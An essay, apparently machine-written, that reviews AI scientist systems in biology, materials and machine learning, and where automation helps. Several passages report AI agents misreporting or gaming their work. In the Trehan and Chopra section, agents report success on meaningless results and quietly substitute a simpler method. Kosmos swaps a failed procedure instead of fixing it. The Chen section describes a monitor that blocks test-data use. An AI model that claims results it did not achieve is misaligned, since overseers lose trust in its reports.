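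In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked experts to check 102 statements from three reports. The experts did their own analyses or literature searches without seeing the evidence Kosmos had used. The counts below are calculated from the study's percentages.

| Basis of the statement | Judged correct | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Published literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
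| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All statements | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The lowest figure matters most because interpretations are where a report makes its scientific claim. It is also the least certain, because it is based on only 19 statements. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

Errors also add up when a conclusion depends on several statements. Suppose that it needs two analyses, one fact from the literature and one interpretation, and that mistakes are independent. The chance that all four are correct is

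$$0.855^2 \times 0.821 \times 0.579 \approx 0.35$$

Real mistakes aren't independent, and some conclusions hold even when a detail is wrong, but a reader would still have to check the whole chain before relying on it. The links to code and papers make checking much easier.

Mitchener and colleagues measure the value of a run in experts' time. Seven research groups estimated that the findings from a 20-cycle run would have taken them 6.14 months on average. The team calculated 4.1 months, assuming 15 minutes to read a paper, two hours for each analysis and 174 working hours a month. Both figures probably overstate the time saved, because a specialist would know which of the 1,500 papers to skip. They also leave out the time needed to find the one in five statements that are wrong.

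### What Kosmos could and couldn't find out

The study presents seven findings. Three reproduce results that human researchers had already reached, and four add something new.

One dataset came from an experiment on mice, in which activating certain brain cells lowered the animals' temperature and protected their brains from injury. Researchers had measured the chemicals in the brains of 17 mice. Kosmos concluded that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, as the researchers had found. For the 15 chemicals that changed most, its estimates were almost identical to theirs.

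Kosmos went further and concluded that the brains weren't making these building blocks from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues say the data couldn't settle this. The measurements gave the amount of each chemical at one moment, but distinguishing recycling from new production requires measuring how quickly the chemicals turn into one another. A biologist would need to run another experiment, which Kosmos can't do.

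In a study of scarring in the heart, Kosmos identified the protein SOD2 as a likely protective factor, and a human analysis reached the same conclusion. Each analysis found 32 significant proteins, 31 of them the same. But one of Kosmos's statistical procedures failed after a series of technical errors, and Kosmos switched to another method instead of fixing the first. It also suggested that a genetic variant disrupts a binding site, although current databases list no predicted binding site there. Laboratory tests of the proposed mechanisms were still under way when the study appeared.

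In a project on type 2 diabetes, Kosmos even invented its own metric for ranking genetic variants that might protect against the disease:

$$\text{score} = \text{PIP} \times (1 + C + E)$$

PIP is the estimated probability that a variant causes the effect rather than just being near the true cause. $C$ counts how many of three kinds of data agree with the effect, and $E$ contributes at most two points for evidence that the variant affects the binding of a protein that controls genes. One of these points comes from ChIP-seq, a laboratory method that finds where such proteins attach to DNA.

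Kosmos then reported that the top fifth of variants had 3.3 times as much ChIP-seq support as the bottom fifth. The score already rewards ChIP-seq evidence, so unless the check used different data, at least some of this agreement is built in and makes the score look better tested than it is.

### Biomni

Biomni, from Stanford University, is closer to a research assistant. To build it, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*Biomni*, 2025) used a language model to extract tasks, software and databases from 100 recent papers in each of 25 areas of biology. People then selected and tested the tools. The resulting environment has 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. When a scientist makes a request, an agent picks the relevant tools, writes a plan and carries it out in code.

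Biologists already had much of the software, but it was scattered, and somebody had to put it in a form that one agent could use.

In its longest reported analysis, Biomni used measurements of 336,162 cell nuclei from developing human skeletons. A scientist gave it detailed instructions, and it worked through ten stages in just over five hours, fixing errors in its code. It recovered known relationships between genes and highlighted three regulators whose role seemed unexpectedly broad. The role of one of them, PBX1, in skeletal development was already well established, so only its apparent breadth was new.

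Another scientist gave Biomni 458 files of glucose and temperature readings from wearable sensors and asked it to find meaningful patterns. Biomni used rises in glucose to infer when people had eaten, then compared their temperatures before and after. It reported an average rise of 2.19°C and interpreted the differences between people as signs of different metabolisms. But the largest rise was 15.56°C. The sensors measured skin temperature, and a change that large is more likely to come from a warm room, a blanket or a faulty sensor than from a meal.

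Huang and colleagues tested Biomni on questions with known answers rather than scoring its reports statement by statement, so it has no figure comparable to Kosmos's 79.4%. Biomni scored 74.4% on a test of searching biological databases, where experts scored 74.7%, and 81.9% on questions about DNA and protein sequences, where experts scored 78.8%. On 52 biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, it scored 17.3%. To save on language-model fees, the team used only an eighth of the question set for the first two tests.

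Biomni can also write instructions for laboratory work. On ten tasks in cloning, which involves copying and joining pieces of DNA, reviewers who didn't know who wrote each plan rated Biomni's as highly as those of an expert with more than five years' experience. In a separate test, a scientist followed its protocol exactly to insert a short guide sequence into a ring of DNA. Bacteria carrying the new DNA grew overnight, and the two colonies the scientist sequenced both had the correct DNA. The procedure was routine, but Biomni supplied the practical detail that Robin leaves to people.

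Jure Leskovec, Biomni's senior researcher, told Ling (2026, *Meet Biomni*) that more than 10,000 scientists were using the system by July 2026, when *Science* published the study. Biomni is free and open source.

### Who does what

| Step | Robin | Co-Scientist | Virtual Lab | Kosmos | Biomni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem | People | People | People | People | People |
| Propose hypotheses or designs | System | System | System | System | System |
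| Plan the work | System writes an outline, people add the details | System suggests experiments | System plans the computer modelling | System plans each analysis | System plans analyses and some lab procedures |
| Do the physical experiment | People | People | People | Earlier researchers | Earlier researchers, or a scientist following its protocol |
| Analyse the data | System, with prompts and checks from people | Mostly people | Mostly people | System | System |
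| Write up the results | People | People | People | System writes reports | System writes reports |

*The more you automate, the less you see* sorts AI scientist systems by four stages: generating hypotheses, running experiments, writing papers and reviewing them. It credits the first version of The AI Scientist with all four stages and Robin with only the first. This is a fair way to compare how much of the cycle each system covers, but it doesn't treat data analysis, Robin's other main job, as a separate stage.

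None of the five systems fits the definition of end-to-end used for The AI Scientist. Kosmos comes closest. It runs a complete cycle of questions, tests and reports on a computer, but each test is a new analysis of existing measurements, such as those from the 17 mice. It can't collect new data when its results raise a new question, as The AI Scientist can by training another network.

### How much time does this save?

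Leskovec argues that "mechanics" hold biology back, rather than a lack of intelligence or ideas. He told Stanford University (2026) that Biomni can do in minutes the reading, data preparation and coding that take scientists weeks or months. Labcompare's *University Trains AI Co-Scientist on bioRxiv Data* reports that one such job originally took 60 hours.

Blekhman thinks the real delays lie elsewhere, in growing cells, breeding mice, recruiting patients, and waiting for grants and ethical approval. He applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction $f$ of a project becomes $s$ times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

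$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

In his example, reading and hypotheses take up 5% of a project. Making them 100 times faster shortens the project by just under 5%.

The two views fit different projects. When the data already exist, analysis might be 90% of the work, and the same hundredfold improvement would make the project about nine times faster. A project that has to wait for mice to age would gain much less. Robin's project falls in between, because its cells needed more than a week to grow before each four-hour test.

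Blekhman's best example is Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. To reach that speed, the company built its own animal facility, got its procedures approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Only one of the six parts of its platform designs drugs. The company is now hiring engineers to connect the laboratory's robots.

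## What changes when robots run the biology experiments?

Robots can mix, grow and measure samples unattended for hours, so they can do much of the bench work that Robin and Co-Scientist left to people. But robots don't make cells grow faster, and measurements still need interpreting. Robots at three laboratories have run experiments chosen by software, in studies of yeast, protein production and new materials.

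### How the new Eve forms a hypothesis

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have updated Eve, the drug-screening robot from King's group, to study yeast biology. The university announced the work in September in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026). *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in detail.

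The 1,933 hypotheses came from pattern-finding software and a statistical model, not a language model. The software searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast and expressed each pattern it found as a logical rule. One rule, for example, picks out strains that grow poorly in lithium chloride. The statistical model then compared the rules with existing measurements of amino acids in 4,678 strains, each missing one gene. The lithium-sensitive strains tended to contain less of the amino acid arginine, which suggests that extra arginine might protect yeast from lithium.

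One GPT-4o agent wrote several versions of an experiment plan, a second picked the best, and a third turned it into a file that software could check. Robots then filled a plate, grew the yeast for 20 hours and measured its growth. They also prepared samples for a mass spectrometer, which measured the chemicals inside the cells.

People prepared stock solutions and reference samples, moved some plates, and carried files between computers that weren't connected. They also reviewed every plan for safety and wrote the paper. The system is therefore not end-to-end, although Brunnsåker and colleagues say it needed no intellectual input beyond setting its scope and limits.

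### What Eve found

The study reports nine hypotheses about how a nutrient or related compound changes yeast's response to a stressful chemical. Eight needed new experiments, but for the ninth, the system found relevant data from an experiment it had already run.

| Compound added | Source of stress | Predicted effect | Measured effect | Specific to that compound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Harm | Harm | Yes |
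| Glutamate | Spermine | Harm | Harm | Yes |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Harm | Protection | No |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Protection | Harm | No |
| Lysine | Concentrated sugar | Harm | Protection | Yes |
| Arginine | Lithium | Protection | No clear effect | No |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Protection | No clear effect | No |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Protection | Protection | Yes |
| Proline (existing data) | Formic acid | Harm | No clear effect | No |

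To measure these effects, the software fitted a model of this form, with a further term for a control compound:

$$\log A = \beta_0 + \beta_s s + \beta_c c + \beta_{sc}\,s\,c$$

Here $A$ is the area under the growth curve, $s$ is 1 if the stressful chemical is present and 0 if not, and $c$ is the concentration of the added compound. The last coefficient, $\beta_{sc}$, shows whether the compound changes the effect of the stress. Caffeine alone cut growth by 53%, and arginine alone cut it by 2.5% for each millimole per litre. Together they cut it by a further 19% for each millimole per litre, which compounds to more than 60% at five millimoles per litre. The control, alanine, caused a further drop of 32% at that concentration, so much of the effect seems specific to arginine.

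Six of the nine tests showed a clear effect, and the system correctly predicted the direction in three of those six, which is no better than guessing would do on average. The sample is tiny, but it gives no sign that the system can predict an effect's direction. The researchers reasonably count some of the unexpected results as findings too, such as lysine's protection against concentrated sugar.

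Even a correct prediction may be right for the wrong reason. The hypotheses assume that adding a nutrient raises its level inside the cell, but glutamate's level did not rise in the spermine test. Of the three correct predictions, only the one about arginine and caffeine held for both the assumed rise and the predicted effect.

Only the aminoadipate experiment was based on an earlier result in the study. After the first formic acid test, a statistical model ranked the chemicals in the cells by how well they predicted growth, and the system tested the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock. Aminoadipate appeared to protect the yeast slightly. But it is toxic by itself, and when formic acid has already stopped most growth, adding aminoadipate can reduce growth only slightly further. This could appear as protection in the model, a problem that Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge.

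In the first formic acid test, alanine, included only as a control, had almost cancelled the acid's effect. This was a much larger surprise, and a biologist might well have followed it up first.

### Thirty thousand recipes for one protein

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that runs a robotic cloud laboratory, chose a problem with a simpler goal. Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells, by mixing the contents of burst bacteria with DNA, raw materials and an energy source. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues), GPT-5 searched for the mixture that made a green fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram.

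GPT-5 designed each plate of reactions, and a program rejected designs that broke the laboratory's rules. Robots mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured the glow. The results then went back to GPT-5. In six months, the system tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates over six rounds. Including other tests, the total was about 36,000 mixtures. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the best published recipe ($698), and made 27% more protein per litre.

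The problem suited robots for several reasons:

- Every ingredient is a liquid, and every reaction fits in a standard plate with 384 wells, so the machines could repeat the same movements for each new recipe.
- The protein glows, so an instrument can estimate how much of it a reaction has made. A price list turns that amount into one number to minimise.
- Each plate tests 78 mixtures, with four copies of each, and a bad mixture spoils only its own wells.
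- Most reactions finish within a day, and there are no living cells to keep healthy.

Smith and colleagues found that GPT-5 made serious design errors on only two of the 480 plates. In one, a unit conversion mistake left every well with nothing but two sugars, so no protein formed.

Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' procedures, and GPT-5 chose only the recipes. The table shows what else changed during the work.

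| Round | Plates | Main changes by people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Reformulated some ingredients that the robots dispensed unreliably |
| 2 | 32 | None reported |
| 3 | 64 | Bought some of the extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | Improved the cell extract and DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis software, more data and the paper with the best published recipe |
| 5 | 62 | None reported |
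| 6 | 128 | Selected designs by grading GPT-5's reasoning |

Results jumped in round 4, but people had changed several things before that round, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the jump came from GPT-5. In the first three rounds, another language model scored the designs as a "principal investigator". Some of the best mixtures came from high-scoring designs and others from low-scoring ones, and results kept improving in rounds 4 and 5 without any scoring.

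### Where the saving came from

Cost per gram is the cost of a litre of reaction mixture divided by the grams of protein it makes. A litre of the recipe published by Olsen and colleagues cost $1,676 and made 2.4 grams. A litre of the best new recipe cost about $1,283 and made 3.04 grams.

The cell extract and the DNA account for more than 90% of the cost of the published recipe. The new recipes use less of both, but the standard set-up put the same amounts in every reaction, so GPT-5 didn't discover this saving by varying them. Based on the published figures, these two ingredients account for about $330 of the $390 saved per litre. If the best new recipe had used as much of them as the old one and still made the same amount of protein, it would have cost about $530 per gram, a saving of 24% instead of 40%.

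GPT-5 still deserves credit for recipes that made more protein from less extract. It also suggested several cheaper ingredients before seeing the published recipe, and Olsen's team had independently found some of them to be important.

The comparison with the published recipe relies on results from small tubes that people filled by hand. The best recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' plates, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. Of the six leading recipes, the cheapest in tubes made the least protein in plates. Machine learning researchers face a similar problem when they test a method on a small neural network and hope it will work on a large one.

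The result may not carry over to other proteins either, because a system that minimises one number for one protein isn't optimising for a recipe that works for all of them. When the researchers tried another of the leading recipes on 12 other proteins, only six showed up clearly in a standard laboratory test, though more sensitive equipment detected nine.

### The A-Lab's new materials

The robots at the A-Lab in Berkeley worked well, but the interpretation of their results led to a long dispute. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. It tried 355 recipes, 37% of which worked. If the first recipes for a compound failed, software used the results to choose the next ones.

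The laboratory scanned each product with x-rays to identify it. A crystal scatters x-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and software compared each product's pattern with the expected patterns. A recipe counted as successful if the target made up more than half of the product.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They examined the 36 compounds they counted as claimed successes, including two that had needed human help, and found errors in the analysis of 35. For 18 compounds, the expected pattern matched the measured one very poorly.

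The most common error, which affected 24 compounds, concerned the order of the atoms. The predicted crystals gave each element its own fixed positions, but in many real crystals two elements share positions at random. The ordered and random versions can produce almost identical x-ray patterns, especially if the elements have similar numbers of electrons. If chemists already know the random version, they need evidence of order before they can call the product new.

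One of the A-Lab's targets, for example, contained tin, antimony, lead and oxygen. Leeman and colleagues could explain its x-ray pattern with two known compounds, one of which belongs to the same family as Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

The A-Lab team issued a correction more than two years after the original paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) explain that the materials were meant to be "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They re-analysed the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and judging four inconclusive, and other scientists reviewed this analysis.

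Szymanski and colleagues withdrew the claim of novelty in their correction, but they still maintain that the laboratory made most of its targets. This is hard to reconcile with the critics' view that most of the products were misidentified. Part of the disagreement may be about how closely a product has to match the predicted crystal, since a sample can contain the right elements in the right proportions without its atoms being ordered as predicted. But that can't explain the very poor matches, which are a problem however a match is defined.

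Such an error can also affect later experiments. The A-Lab stopped working on a target once its software reported success, so a false success would end the search too early. It also recorded the reactions it observed and used them to rule out other recipes, in some cases up to 80%. A misidentified product could therefore lead it to skip a recipe that would have worked. The critics didn't show that this happened, but Ding and colleagues warn that once a false result enters a system's stored knowledge, later runs treat it as established.

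Ding and colleagues classed nine of the systems they surveyed as closed-loop. Only one of these, a 2020 materials system called CAMEO, had been independently validated by physical experiments, and it did not use a language model.

### Sparse, delayed and noisy feedback

Zitnik argues that AI systems for biomedicine will have to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback. The review calls the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back "still often anecdotal", even though laboratories have confirmed findings from several systems. Eve and the Ginkgo project illustrate all three difficulties with feedback.

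**Sparse feedback** means few results to learn from. Eve tested only eight of its 1,933 original hypotheses, including one it tested with existing data. The aminoadipate hypothesis came later, from Eve's own results. The Ginkgo project had thousands of results, but GPT-5 could use one round's results to design the next only five times.

Testing many molecules together can help. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), language-model agents designed short strands of DNA that stick to a chosen target, and learned from pooled measurements over several rounds. Tests against several targets then showed that many of the strands also stuck to the wrong ones. The agents traced the problem to particular patterns in the DNA and switched to other designs. If the agents had measured only how well each strand stuck to its intended target, these strands would have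 looked successful.

**Delayed feedback** makes it harder to tell which decision led to a result. Eve's yeast needed 20 hours to grow, and Zitnik expects that AI scientists will have to reason over days to months. In the Ginkgo project, people had changed the extract, the DNA and GPT-5's tools by the time the fourth round's results arrived.

**Noisy feedback** means that the same experiment gives different results. In the first Ginkgo round, identical mixtures on the same plate sometimes varied by more than 40%. If $\sigma$ is the variation between wells and each mixture has $n$ copies, the typical error in comparing two mixtures is

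$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With four copies of each mixture and 40% variation, the error is 28%, so a real improvement of 10% would be almost impossible to detect. GPT-5 pointed out the problem in its notes. Ginkgo's staff then tested the ingredients by hand and changed several of them, which lowered the variation to 17% and the error to 12%. Without this manual work, the robots would have needed about 22 copies of each mixture instead of four to get the same precision.

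Under Zitnik's proposal, scientists would choose the experiments. The AI would keep reviewing hypotheses as results arrive and record which hypothesis led to each result. This is a smaller role than GPT-5 had at Ginkgo, but it suits problems where one experiment takes months and no single number defines success.

### Which advantages do robots reproduce?

Robot labs come closest to machine learning in the number of tests they can run at once. Scientific American reports that the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million cell experiments a week. Robots can also work through the night and take text instructions from software. But people first have to build a setting in which those instructions work, much as they prepared templates for The AI Scientist. In the A-Lab's early days, people even had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

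Automatic scoring works for robot-run experiments, as it does in machine learning, only when an instrument measures what the researchers care about. The brightness of a glowing protein is a good measure of how much of the protein is present. An x-ray pattern can also be measured automatically, but the same pattern can fit two different materials.

Robots make failed biology experiments cheaper by saving labour, but these failures still cost more than those in machine learning. Smith and colleagues say that reagents and consumables make up most of the cost of experiments in an autonomous laboratory. A failed mixture uses up its ingredients, whereas a script that crashes after a few seconds costs almost nothing.

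Fast iteration is the advantage of machine learning that robots do least to reproduce in biology. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls iteration the bottleneck in much of life science and says autonomous laboratories can remove that bottleneck. The project averaged one round a month, or one every three weeks towards the end, while a small machine learning experiment could go through hundreds of cycles in a month. The reactions usually took only 20 hours, a small part of the time between rounds. Better scheduling and more automated preparation could shorten the gaps, but even back-to-back 20-hour reactions would allow only 36 rounds in 30 days.

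Andrew Beam, the chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, doubts that science most needs more experiments. He told Scientific American that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are limited by intelligence, not by the number of tests. His company sells AI for scientific reasoning, so he has an interest in that answer, just as OpenAI has an interest in its own. At the A-Lab, the bottleneck was instead working out what the robots had made, which took chemists more than two years, while the robots' work took 17 days.

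## What does the record since 2024 show about which research is easier to automate?

AI scientist systems have completed more steps of research without people in machine learning than in any other field. It is less clear whether automation has also achieved the most there. The systems have done well on machine learning problems that a program could score quickly, and much worse on projects that were hard to set up or judge. One of the most important results since 2024 came from theoretical computer science, where a computer can check a proof exactly.

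### Beating published methods

*DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier systems produced weak papers because they lacked a goal. The researchers gave their own system three published methods, each among the best at its task, and had it search for better ones. They had first reproduced the methods by hand, so the system started with working code and test scripts. Three experts checked its output as it ran.

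A language model gives each new idea three marks from 0 to 100, for usefulness ($v_u$), quality ($v_q$) and how much a test would reveal about unexplored territory ($v_e$). The system then tests the idea with the highest total:

$$w_u v_u + w_q v_q + \kappa v_e$$

The weights $w_u$ and $w_q$ favour ideas that look promising, while a larger $\kappa$ makes the system try unfamiliar ones more often. If an idea beats the existing method, the system runs further experiments and writes a paper.

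| Task | Measure | Best human method | DeepScientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find which agent in a team caused a failure, and when | Accuracy on hand-made cases | 12.1% | 29.3% |
| The same task | Accuracy on computer-generated cases | 16.7% | 47.5% |
| Make a language model write faster | Pieces of text per second | 190.25 | 193.90 |
| Detect AI-written text | Chance of ranking an AI text above a human one | 0.800 | 0.863 |

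The gain in writing speed is under 2%, and the system made hundreds of attempts at each task, so luck may explain part of it. The result for the text detector is more convincing because the detector also took about half as long as the best earlier one.

These successes were rare. The system produced about 5,000 ideas, tested 1,100 and made progress with 21. It used about 20,000 chip-hours, or 950 per success. At the mid-2026 AWS price for an H100, each success would cost about $4,900, compared with about $20 for a complete paper from The AI Scientist.

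Experts examined 300 of the failures and found that about 60% failed because of coding errors. Nearly all the others ran properly but didn't improve on the existing method. If the sample is representative, about 450 ideas were properly tested, and fewer than one in 20 of those worked. Perfect coding would have raised the number of successes from 21 to about 50, but most of the ideas would still have failed.

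The system's choice of ideas did help. When the researchers tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each task, almost none succeeded, compared with 1 to 3% of those the system selected.

Three experienced reviewers gave its five papers an average of 5.00, close to the 5.08 average for all ICLR 2025 submissions. They praised the ideas but gave soundness an average of 2.27, below the conference average of 2.59. *CodeScientist*, another machine learning system from 2025, claimed 19 discoveries from hundreds of experiments. *CodeScientist* (2025) reports that six were judged at least minimally sound and slightly new after outside review, code checks and attempts to repeat them.

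### Ten safety problems with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave their agents ten problems in August 2026, including deception, sycophancy, inventing facts and helping with harmful requests. The agents worked on small language models.

For each problem, four agents surveyed the literature. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of these five proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the score with the other agents. A separate monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

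The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

$$c = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

For example, a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the results across those benchmarks, $(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n)^{1/n}$. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. The agents therefore had to make progress on every benchmark. This mattered because when the researchers let them optimise a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

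According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of ten problems. For every problem, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. They averaged 2.5 years' experience in the field and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours.

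This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could test about 150 methods and keep the best, whereas the researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed. Anthropic's most striking figures are for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The human figure is an average over six people, though, and the agents' method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

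The agents were cheap, however. Each cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the cost of the chips. The researchers earned $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for one idea.

The agents seem to have succeeded more by testing many versions of known methods than by original thinking. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The 30 runs that started from a human idea had similar results to the 30 that didn't.

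An earlier experiment followed the same pattern, and people again chose the problem and the score. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. After 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, the agents reached 0.97 on a scale where 1.0 means matching a model trained on correct answers.

### Three failures out of four

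Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, gave their system less help, to test whether language models could get from an idea to a paper with simple tools and little guidance. They chose machine learning because its experiments are entirely digital. The system suggested ideas based on more than 135 published papers, and the researchers picked four after asking the papers' authors for advice. Three of the four projects failed.

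One of the failed projects combined a learned simulation of an environment with a search through possible future actions. Training was so slow that it ran into time limits after completing only 1% of its steps. The coding agent treated the slowness as a bug and switched to a simpler method, which no longer tested the idea. Another project's plan called for training on a fixed set of recorded data, but the chosen method has to learn by interacting with its environment.

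The agents also reported success when the results were clearly meaningless. In one case, the system continued an experiment even though its baseline performed 95% worse than published results, so beating that baseline would not have been evidence of progress.

The fourth project tested whether a model's inconsistent answers reveal that someone is trying to get round its safety rules. The method had serious weaknesses, and the system wrote a paper explaining them. The paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers written mainly by AI. Even in this project, a person had to point out faulty output.

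Four projects, each with one or two runs, are too few to establish a failure rate. The study also used models from 2025, and a current coding agent would probably avoid some of these mistakes. But all four projects were digital, so working in software was not enough to make research easy to automate.

### A proof that a computer can check

A mathematical proof avoids many of these difficulties. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, including a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture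 for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction. This is more original than improving a known training method. A proof also needs no repeated runs to rule out luck, whereas even a careful machine learning benchmark gives only partial evidence that a method works in general. But mathematicians had already chosen the problem and knew why it mattered, and Lean can't judge whether a problem is important.

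### Is it the medium or the task?

The May 2026 survey *AutoResearch AI* calls the advantage of computational fields "substrate-level rather than task-level", meaning that it comes from the digital medium, not the research itself. On this view, thinking of a good question or interpreting a surprising result is no easier in machine learning than in biology.

If the survey is right, the same agents should be able to work on other subjects as long as the work is digital. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) tested this with teams of agents that share results and criticise each other's plans before running them. In improving the training of a small language model, the system reached a target in 34 experiments, while an earlier agent had needed 65. On 24 biomedical tasks, such as predicting which drugs might disturb the heart's rhythm, its average leaderboard percentile was 74, compared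 with 66 for the strongest other agent.

On a task that involved predicting how mutations affect a protein, the system found a method whose predictions had a 0.840 correlation with laboratory results, up from 0.747. The same method raised the average correlation across 217 such datasets from 0.657 to 0.700. The agents did not need to experiment on cells because other researchers had already made the measurements.

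*Aster* (Bicker, 2026) describes a commercial agent that can improve any program if someone supplies a script to score it. The agent set records in mathematics, chip programming, single-cell biology and language-model training. In a neuroscience task, it matched the best human result using less than 1/190 of the computing power.

Both studies support the survey's argument, but every task in them also had an automatic score, so they can't show whether the digital medium or the score mattered more. Two other cases help separate these factors. Trehan and Chopra's projects were digital, yet three of the four failed. GPT-5's search for a cheaper protein recipe succeeded even though it required physical experiments, but it had a single number to minimise and robots to run the tests. These cases suggest that a good score makes an automated search possible, and that working digitally makes it fast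 and cheap.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related argument in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that AI companies wouldn't need robots to automate AI research, because their researchers' jobs "can be done fully virtually". He accepted that the supply of computing power would still limit them.

Later systems have shown that agents can do much of this virtual work. But virtual work can still be hard to automate when no program can score the result, as with a book that a historian writes from scanned documents.

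Aschenbrenner's argument also concerns research at leading AI companies, where the most important experiments may be very large. *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2* lists his suggestions for coping with scarce computing power, including running small tests, avoiding bugs and building better intuitions about what will work. Small tests help only if their results carry over to large models.

The evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that their methods still worked on somewhat larger models. They also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, look for training data that would improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is good evidence that agents can contribute to work on a frontier model. But the agent only adjusted an existing model, and the score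 again came from an automated audit.

A single run to train a new frontier model, by contrast, can cost tens of millions of dollars. Weng and colleagues consider their own approach impractical for such training and for making new drugs, because too few ideas succeed. Chen and colleagues expect safety research to slow down too when a failure appears only after an agent has worked for days. Frontier machine learning may therefore resemble laboratory biology more than it resembles the small experiments that were automated first.

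### What a hundredfold speedup is worth

Amdahl's law, which Blekhman applied to biology projects, also helps compare fields. The table uses invented figures for two projects that would each take 100 days without AI. In each, AI does a share $p$ of the work 100 times faster, and the rest takes as long as before.

| Share automated, $p$ | Time with AI | Speedup | Limit if AI worked instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
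| 0.9 | 10.9 days | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 60.4 days | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The first project might be a small machine learning study that is mostly reading, coding and analysis, and the second a biology study in which cells have to grow. A faster model would hardly help the second project, but automating more of it would. Raising the automated share $p$ from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the speedup to 2.0, more than an infinitely fast AI could achieve at 0.4.

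The value of $p$ depends on the project as well as the field. Suppose a frontier machine learning project needs 30 days of planning, coding and analysis and 90 days of training. Then $p$ is only 0.25, and making the planning, coding and analysis 100 times faster cuts the total from 120 days to about 90.

Amdahl's law describes how quickly one project finishes, not how many a laboratory can run at once. Agents are easy to copy, so they could also run many projects in parallel until they ran out of chips, laboratory space or people to check the results. The law also doesn't account for quality. If the automated work contains mistakes, the time people spend finding them belongs in the slow part.

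### Why early successes can mislead

Builders choose problems they expect to succeed on, so early systems show which problems within a field were easiest to automate, not how easy the whole field is to automate.

This can make the wrong field look easier. Suppose one field has four problems with difficulties of 1, 9, 9 and 9, and another has four problems, each with a difficulty of 3. Builders looking for the easiest problem will start with the first field, although the second is much easier on average.

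Success rates can mislead in the same way. Imagine that 20% of a field's problems have a quick, reliable score. A system solves 80% of those but only 5% of the rest, so its success rate over the whole field is

$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.20$$

If its builders test it only on problems with a score, they will report 80%.

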